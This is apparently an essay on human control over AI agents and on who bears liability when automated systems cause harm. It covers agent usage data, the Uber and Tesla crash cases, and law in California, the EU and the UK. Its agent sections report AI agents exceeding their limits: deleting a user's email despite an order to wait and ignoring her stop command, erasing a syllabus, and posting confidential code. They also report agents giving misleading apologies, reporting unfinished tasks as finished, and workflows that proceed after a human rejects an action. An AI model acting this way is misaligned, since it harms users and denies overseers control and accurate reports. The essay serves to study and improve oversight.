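Use has changed a great deal since then. In August, Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts with the automated check that had beaten its 1,053 testers. Anthropic reported at the time that a quarter of sessions already started with permission checks switched off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the old default. One engineer quoted in the article started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and the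 engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day by running several agents at once. Nearly 29 per cent of employees ran at least five together at some point that week, while about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own.

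One can read these figures as a sign that people are losing control. A sleeping engineer cannot interrupt an agent, and someone running five agents cannot follow them all closely. People also seem to be less involved in harder work. When agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models worked on the simplest tasks, 87 per cent of their actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks.

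Anthropic interprets its own figures differently. It thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would explain why they both approve less and interrupt more. On this view, oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters. The agent contributes too by stopping to ask for clarification, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. OpenAI's data give this view some support. Over half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a newer OpenAI figure from November, that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

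The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it looks, because a run can contain many actions or few. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice set off about five actions and each instruction from an expert about twelve. If new users resemble those novices and experienced users those experts, the agent takes:

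*5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 actions per interruption for a new user*

*12 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 133 actions per interruption for an experienced user*

Experienced users would then interrupt more runs but let more actions pass between interruptions. The comparison is rough because the later study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the product. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

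In the same study, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This division suits programming better than lending, because a programmer can run the finished code and see whether it works, even if she never saw how the agent wrote it. A wrongly refused loan produces no error message, and the bakery's owner may simply go elsewhere. Monitoring also works only for failures that people notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

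### The agent that emptied an inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts the incident and quotes Yue's posts about it.

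Her instruction was clear, and the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait while condensing the mail to fit its working memory.

Yue could not have known which message the agent would delete first or when it would lose the instruction. But she knew that the real inbox was bigger than the one she had tested, and someone in her job could be expected to know that agents condense long material and may lose part of it. She could have used the test inbox to check whether a message from her phone would stop the agent, or denied it permission to delete messages. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". On Matthias's view, she lacked control over the deletions, while on Kiener's, she had an earlier chance to guard against this type of harm and could be asked why she had not taken it.

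An ordinary user would have a better excuse. A human assistant who is told to wait for permission will normally remember, and the agent's fluent replies would give the user no sign that it might forget. More of the responsibility would lie with the people who built the agent, because they were better placed to know how it handled long material and whether users could stop it remotely.

An agent's apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, even when it sounds like someone accepting blame. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the instruction had dropped out of its working memory, that reply was misleading, and the agent may have "remembered" only because her question repeated the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports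 that another agent deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then blamed its "own carelessness".

Tests suggest that neither incident was a freak event. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. In one, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and it posts her confidential code there under her name. The agents could complete every task without overstepping, but they did something unauthorised in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent, depending on the model and the software around it, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Since the tasks came from known failures, agents probably overstep less often in everyday work.

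Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. Zhang and colleagues did not assign which agents would consult, so consultation may not have caused the difference. Consultation is still a plausible cause, because the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed.

A user who watches an agent complete a task properly once learns that it can do so, but learns little about how often it will. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models attempted 648 tasks up to four times each. For 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded without breaking the limits, but on average only 34 per cent of attempts at a task did. Many of the other attempts may have failed because the agent lacked skill, not because it broke the limits.

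## Who is held liable when the person involved had little control

Summer Yue's agent deleted only her own email, so she had nobody to compensate. When an automated system kills a stranger, courts have to decide who pays and who deserves punishment, and the person nearest to the system is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system.

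### Where moral crumple zones form

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water in the reactor, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid much less attention to the designers of the control room, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

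Elish is describing more than scapegoating, because the rules themselves can direct blame towards the operator. Under American certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the plane, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A federal regulation also makes the pilot directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

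Some accidents produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly and the software failed. The machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing that it had. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that the danger of a moral crumple zone is greatest right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. She was writing about public perceptions of blame and did not address legal liability.

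### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software was travelling at 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, before it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it finally determined that a crash was imminent, it did not brake hard because Uber had designed the system to leave emergency responses to the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes.

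The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact that killed Herzberg, and she began to steer two hundredths of a second before it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that police said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program.

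The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Marc Green, who runs a consultancy on human perception, objects to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. Vasquez had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and Green thinks such repetition was bound to dull her attention. If he is right, it is odd to treat the company that designed the job as only a contributor.

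Prosecutors distinguished between Uber and Vasquez more sharply than the NTSB had. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

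Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, but Vasquez could have seen the road through her windscreen, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It is reasonable to blame her for looking away. But the NTSB also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had removed the safeguards that might have compensated for it. Elish's idea fits how punishment was distributed better than it fits the finding that Vasquez was at fault. Only she got a criminal record, although several other people had made choices that left Herzberg's life dependent on one bored employee.

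### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury divided the blame differently in August 2025, in a case involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

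Tesla had a good case about the last few seconds before the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side accepted before the trial. McGee knew that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on, and he had overridden the car's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that in the final five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

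The case against Tesla concerned what it had done earlier. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. During his three months with the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had records of this misuse but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his access. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. The car had also detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake.

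Tesla asked the judge to rule that McGee was the sole cause. She refused, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a cause need not be the main one. The plaintiffs had to show that the car was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the injuries. A car can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, even carelessly. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. None of this requires anyone at Tesla to have had control of the car that night.

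The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If those sums are a third of the total loss, the jury valued the whole of it at about:

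*$42.6 million ÷ 0.33 ≈ $129 million*

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and only Tesla has to pay them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lobbies for American business, listed Tesla's appeal as still pending in August, so the result could change. Tesla (2025) had argued in its motion to the trial court that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million but would not change the finding of fault.

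The jury assigned McGee most of the fault but still held Tesla partly responsible. That outcome may have depended partly on who was hurt. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most American states a driver found 67 per cent responsible would collect nothing. If such a driver suffered $3 million of injuries, a few states would award her $990,000 to reflect the manufacturer's 33 per cent share of the fault, but most would award her nothing. A driver who believes the crash was her own fault may never sue, which is one of the harms Elish feared.

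### How people divide blame

Awad and colleagues tested ordinary people's judgements in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian while control was shared between a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver intervened wrongly. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it.

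Awad and colleagues found that when only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty automated cars, and argued that legislators, not juries, should set safety standards.

The split in McGee's case fits their prediction, but it is only one verdict, and he had made an obvious mistake for which jurors might have assigned him 67 per cent of the blame anyway. The jury also punished Tesla severely. Jurors hear days of evidence about design choices, far more than a short story could include, so the bias may be stronger among newspaper readers than among jurors. That would be consistent with Elish's account of the Therac-25, where months of investigation came before the headlines.

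The same thing could happen to people who use AI agents. In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) imagine an AI travel agent that books a hotel in a dangerous area. Its developer can say that the agent acted at the user's request, and the user takes the blame for a choice she never saw. They describe a moral crumple zone as accountability spread thinly over many people, which is nearly the reverse of what Elish meant, blame that lands on one person. Both can happen. The remedy for thinly spread blame is to name somebody who must pay, while the remedy for concentrated blame is to let the operator, or her victim, point to others who share responsibility.

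### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might also try to blame the software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee used the case to illustrate this defence in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), but said it knew of no defendant who had won with it.

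The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban therefore covers the whole supply chain, from the maker of a model to the business that uses it.

The statute still lets a defendant present any other defence, including evidence about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable, and argue that another person or company was at fault. The April 2025 version of the bill did not spell this out, and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text does spell it out, which addresses that objection. A claimant still has to prove every element of her case, as one of the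 bill's supporters acknowledged.

Suppose the bank that refused the bakery were in Sacramento. Under AB 316, it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own that the bakery's income was too seasonal. It could say that a data service had started counting supermarkets as similar firms without warning, and that no careful lender would have expected the agent to make such a comparison. This last argument is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do. AB 316 bars it as a claim about autonomy but allows it as a claim about foreseeability, and judges will have to decide how to tell the two apart. In most cases the statute will probably change the arguments more than the result, because lawyers will have to talk about what people did.

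### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly treats software as a product. Lawyers had disputed whether its 1985 predecessor covered software. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. She can sue the maker of the finished product or the maker of a component that made it defective, which helps when the fault lies deep in a supply chain. Makers also remain liable for defects introduced later by updates under their control, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

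Proof is often the hardest part of a case about software, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the company. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

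Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a claimant's country does so, she generally cannot sue a private company under the directive and would have to rely on the older national rules.

None of this would help the bakery, even in a country that met the deadline, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for business. Discrimination and breaches of privacy alone do not qualify either. The directive therefore offers almost nothing to someone turned down by a faulty lending model, though it does a great deal for someone hit by a car with faulty software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it was dropping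 the proposal.

### Moving responsibility away from the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the moral crumple zone more directly, by changing who counts as responsible for the driving. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

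The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she cannot be guilty of an offence such as speeding or careless driving that arises from how it drives. She still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the warning period does, so how much it protects her will depend on the length of that period. A regulator can fine the company or order it to fix a fault, and managers may commit a crime if they hide safety information.

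Under these rules, a driver in an authorised car who looked at her phone before a crash would not face prosecution for how the car drove unless it had given her enough warning to take over. The rules would not protect Vasquez or McGee, because neither had a car approved to drive without supervision. The Act distinguishes vehicles that drive themselves from those that only assist the driver, who remains fully responsible. It also restricts marketing that could confuse the two. Tesla once ran a commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

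Most of the Act needs further regulations before it takes effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to finish implementing it in the second half of 2027, and to allow small trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the user's immunity is not yet in force.

Compensation already works in a similar way. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the sensor, the software or an update was to blame.

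### The bakery's claim

The bakery's owner wants compensation for the profit she lost when the hotel went elsewhere, say £9,000. She has no easy way to claim it under English law, and she would have to prove something different for each basis of liability.

| Basis | What she must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The bank owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused her loss | Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and a lender does not normally owe such a duty to someone it turns down |
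| Employer-style liability | An employee wronged her while doing the bank's work | Refusing a loan is not usually a legal wrong, and the law does not treat software as an employee |
| Strict liability | The refusal was of a kind the rule covers, and it caused her loss | No general rule of this kind exists for loans |

Suppose that a court did accept a duty of care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide whether someone had been careless. A precaution is reasonable if:

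*cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm*

If the agent refuses 150 young firms a year and 20 of them are sound businesses that each lose £9,000 as a result, the expected loss per refusal is 20 ÷ 150 × £9,000, or £1,200. Telephoning each firm before refusing it might cost £20. A bank that skipped the call to save £20 would look careless, even if nobody there could have predicted which 20 firms the agent would wrongly refuse. Negligence therefore requires control over the arrangement, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think blame does, but not over each refusal.

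She would then have to prove that the carelessness caused her own loss. She has a good case on the missing phone call, because she would have mentioned the hotel. She would have more trouble if she complained that the bank had never tested the agent on young firms. If testing would have cut the wrong refusals from 20 to 12, the chance that hers was among the 8 avoided is 40 per cent, and a civil court normally requires more than 50. All 20 owners could lose for the same reason, even though eight of them were refused loans because of the bank's carelessness.

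Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit at work, however carefully it chose and trained them. It works well when a clerk carelessly gives an applicant false information. To extend it to an AI agent that refused a business owner a loan, a court would have to ask whether a competent loan officer would have behaved as the agent did. The owner could then point out that a good officer would have asked about new contracts, and she would not need to find out who wrote the agent's instructions or how it was tested. But she would still have to show that the bank's own staff would have owed her compensation for the same refusal, and they probably would not have.

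Under strict liability, a bakery owner who was refused a loan would not have to prove that the bank was careless. Strict liability works well for a car crash because everyone agrees that a pedestrian's death is a harm. A loan refusal is harder to classify, since a bank is supposed to refuse some applicants and even a perfect lender would disappoint many. The owner would have to prove that the bank was wrong to refuse her, so the court would need a standard for correct refusals and would have to judge the bakery's prospects instead of the bank's care.

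A claim under a specific statute may be more promising than any of these, because Parliament has already defined the wrong. If the owner trades in her own name and the bank ignored her right to contest an automated decision, data protection law lets her claim compensation for the damage this caused, and the bank avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. If the agent rated her lower because of her ethnic origin, she could sue for discrimination.

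### Is liability without control fair?

Making a company pay when nobody in it did anything wrong can seem unjust, but the usual reply is that owing compensation does not imply blame, and that the bank profits from the agent and can adjust it, while the applicant can do neither. If the bank does not bear the loss, the applicant will. The bank can also spread the loss across its borrowers. If the 20 wrong refusals cost £180,000 a year and the bank makes 3,000 loans in that time, it can recover the money by charging £60 more per loan.

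This reply is much weaker when the defendant is an individual. A traveller whose agent books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city has no customers to share the cost with, and she may have had no say in how the agent worked. The argument from risk and benefit supports liability much more strongly for companies that build or deploy systems than for people who merely use them. Neither that argument nor Kiener's idea that someone can owe an answer without being at fault justifies punishment.

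Companies more often object that such liability deters useful technology. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made this argument in support of Tesla in July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese news site. The site also reported that a political committee linked to one of Tesla's lobbying firms had given money to the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

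The danger is real if the rule covers only machines. Suppose that the agent wrongly refuses 20 sound firms a year whom a clerk would have accepted, but accepts 60 whom clerks used to refuse. The bank makes £1,500 from each extra loan:

*gain to the bank: 60 × £1,500 = £90,000*

*compensation to the firms wrongly refused: 20 × £9,000 = £180,000*

Unless the agent saves the bank at least £90,000 on staff, the bank will go back to using clerks. Forty more sound firms a year will then be refused a loan, and the bank will owe them nothing because a person turned them down. If the bank also had to pay for clerks' wrong refusals, it would owe 60 × £9,000, or £540,000, and would keep the agent. So the objection counts against singling out automated decisions at least as much as it counts against strict liability. But few people would want courts to review every loan that a bank clerk refuses. A negligence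 rule is a cheaper way to avoid pushing the bank back to clerks, because it lets the bank keep a carefully tested system without paying for its remaining mistakes.

The objection is less convincing in the Tesla case. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors already used geographical limits to restrict its driver-assistance system to suitable roads, so the feature Tesla lacked did exist. A manufacturer that faces liability for omitting it has a reason to add it, and can still sell the car. The $200 million in punitive damages is harder to defend on these grounds than the $42.6 million in compensatory damages, because a company that already pays for its share of the harm has some reason to prevent it. Punitive damages make more sense if most victims never sue or cannot recover damages, as with drivers whom juries find mostly at fault.

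Liability is also worthless if the company has no money to pay. A start-up might sell a lending agent to 50 banks, cause £9 million of losses and close. Compulsory insurance is the standard answer, and the British rules for self-driving cars show how it can give priority to compensating the victim. An insurer may also require tests that a regulator never thought of, since it will have to pay for faults the tests miss. But an insurer needs data on past losses to set a price, and a system that changes every few months has little useful history. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, the policy protects victims but removes much of the developers' incentive to take care. An excess that the developer pays on each claim would restore part of that incentive.

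### What a payment leaves undone

Uber's settlement gave Herzberg's family money without a trial. If Tesla had agreed to settle for $60 million, Benavides Leon's family would also have avoided a trial, but no jury would have decided whether Autopilot was defective. Settlements help people who need the money soon, but they let a company pay without answering questions in public.

Even a verdict may reveal little about the jurors' reasoning. The Miami jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, but Marquette Law School could say only that their decision "suggests" they accepted the plaintiffs' theories about unsuitable roads and poor monitoring of drivers. An engineer would have to guess which change would have satisfied them.

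The most detailed public account of Herzberg's death came from the NTSB, which does not award compensation or assign fault or liability. American law also bars its reports from use as evidence in claims for damages. This leaves the agency free to focus on how to prevent the next crash. After the Tempe crash, Uber made the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking available while its software was driving. Paying the family more would not have identified the need for this change.

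A bank can treat compensation as a running cost in the same way. If it paid the bakery's owner £9,000, she could put the money towards an oven, but she would not learn that the agent had compared her with supermarkets, so she would not know whether to apply again. The agent would also keep making that comparison. If only one wrongly refused owner in ten complained, the bank would pay £18,000 a year, and it might well decide that this was cheaper than finding the fault.

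## How organisations can keep people in effective control

Compensation would reach the bakery's owner only after the hotel had found another supplier. To avoid refusing the next sound bakery, the bank needs to give its staff the power to direct, stop and correct the agent. Staff can do most of the directing before the agent opens its first application.

### Limits and owners

IMDA revised its framework for AI agents in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations to ask first whether a task suits an agent, since a program with fixed steps may do the job better. If they do use an agent, it should have only the tools and data it needs. For example, the loan agent needs to read the bakery's accounts but doesn't need to change them.

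A bank can put a limit in the agent's instructions or build it into the surrounding software. IMDA recommends building limits into the software where possible, because an agent may lose or ignore an instruction but cannot use a tool it has no access to. If Summer Yue's agent had lacked permission to delete anything, it could not have deleted her email, even after losing its instruction to wait.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses such limits for its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that lists the records it may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent can make payments without the director approving each one, but it cannot transfer more than she allowed, even if its reasoning is faulty.

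Limits can also depend on the type of task. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

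Asking whether review is realistic stops a company from giving someone 36 seconds a file and counting that as a safeguard. A loan refusal probably belongs in the middle group under Dayos's scoring. A wrong refusal can cost a firm thousands of pounds and the bank can only partly undo it, but an officer has time to check the decision before the letter goes out.

Someone also has to be accountable for the arrangement as a whole. IMDA suggests dividing duties among the leaders who decide what agents may do, the teams that build and test them, security staff, and the employees who use them. On its own, this division could recreate the many hands problem inside one company. PwC Singapore avoids this for an agent that drafts internal reports by naming a "use case owner", who remains accountable for whether the agent suits the task and whether people oversee it properly. The risk specialists, the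 builders and the staff who check the drafts have their own duties, but anyone with a complaint knows to ask the owner first.

### A written agenda

Limits prevent some mistakes, but an agent cannot learn from them how to treat a seasonal bakery. Baum and colleagues want anticipatory oversight to cover such cases too. They start from older research on automation, which divides a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. When an agent handles dozens of items an hour, a supervisor cannot monitor every step without losing the speed that made the agent attractive. Most of the supervisor's control therefore has to come from planning and teaching beforehand and from learning afterwards.

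Managers already delegate to employees in this way, but an employee picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues and can say whether she has understood them. An agent does neither reliably, so the person in charge has to write more down. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda and describe four kinds of content. For the loan agent, the head of lending might write:

- **Purposes:** lend to small firms that can repay, including new ones.
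- **Boundaries:** consult only the company register and two named data services, and never send a refusal without an officer's decision.
- **Considerations:** treat a signed contract as evidence of future income, and do not count a short trading history as a reason to refuse by itself.
- **Escalation conditions:** pass the file to an officer if the agent would refuse the loan, if two sources disagree about the firm's income, or if refusals of young firms rise sharply within a month.

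The agent has to weigh the considerations as reasons rather than apply them as fixed rules. Uneven income usually counts against a loan applicant, but it should count much less against a bakery if every bakery is busy in December. Baum and colleagues doubt that any list of rules could cover all such combinations. They expect the person in charge to write a first version, let the agent work, compare the results with the agenda and revise it, repeatedly.

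The comparison often reveals an unwritten commitment. The research leader in their example realises how much she cares about supervising students only when she sees a week's declined meetings together. The head of lending might likewise agree with each of 40 refusals but still be unhappy that 30 of the firms were less than two years old.

### Four ways an agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four failures and say who must answer for each. The examples in the third column come from the invented bank.

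| Failure | What goes wrong | At the bank | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The head of lending never wrote that new contracts count | Head of lending |
| Translation | The software cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | The settings accept only numerical limits, so the line about contracts disappears | Developer |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while it works | It emails a refusal that it should have passed to an officer | Developer |
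| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the results with the agenda | The monthly list of refusals goes unread | Head of lending, or the developer if the records are unreadable |

The bakery's owner would receive the same letter in all four cases, so the bank needs records to tell the cases apart. It also has to name someone for each task, because the person who writes the agenda and the person who inspects the results may never have met. Otherwise, only the bank as a whole is responsible for an inspection failure, and each employee can assume that somebody else was reading the list.

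Baum and colleagues say an organisation should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if the software cannot hold an agenda of this kind, or if nobody can check the results against it. They believe current agents mostly fall short of this standard, and cite a test of live systems that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as finished when it was not.

A bank that accepted this could still use agents for the parts of the job that staff can easily check. The private banking arm of OCBC, a Singapore bank, has agents that read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. Staff check the figures and approve the memo, and the agents make no decisions about credit or which clients to accept.

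### Checkpoints while the agent works

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments) or unusual (such as trying to open a database outside the agent's normal work). The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If the agent proposes a complicated plan, the person may need to edit it rather than accept or reject it as it stands. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require written reasons for approvals as well as rejections, whereas the bank's clerk had to justify only her overrides.

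The request for approval must also come before the agent does anything irreversible. After that, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, the agent is only notifying the person, who no longer controls the outcome. When no supervisor is available, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. For a loan, the bank should block the software from sending a refusal, so that the application stays open until an officer returns. If the software instead treated the lack of a reply as a refusal of the loan, the safeguard would harm the applicant.

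IMDA also suggests monitoring reviewers' override rates and response times. A low override rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the model is rarely wrong. Response times are slightly more informative, because a reviewer who takes eight seconds cannot have read a file that needs twelve minutes. But a reviewer who takes twelve minutes may not have spent them reading, so the bank would still need planted files to find out what she catches.

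Some remedies do not rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend scheduling breaks and changes of task for every reviewer, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend that nobody who gains from the approval of an agent's output should oversee it. At the bank, an officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate should not review refusals. These proposals draw on research into attention and automation, but nobody has yet shown how well they work together in overseeing AI agents.

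People may hesitate to stop a system if they can only leave it running or shut it down completely. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) proposes systems whose autonomy people can adjust during use, one function at a time. For example, a head of lending could suspend an AI agent's power to propose loan refusals but let it continue collecting documents.

### Whether the reject button works

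Asking a person to approve an action gives them no control if the software ignores their answer. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this on public workflows built with n8n, a program for automating office tasks. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once choosing "Approve" and once "Reject". Of the 59 workflows they could compare, 55 stopped after a rejection and four carried on.

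Three of the four workflows never checked whether the person had approved or rejected the item, and one of those published a social media post regardless. The fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who only looked for one would have passed them. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so four in 59 is not a reliable rate for workflows in general. It is still enough to justify testing both the approve and reject options before launch.

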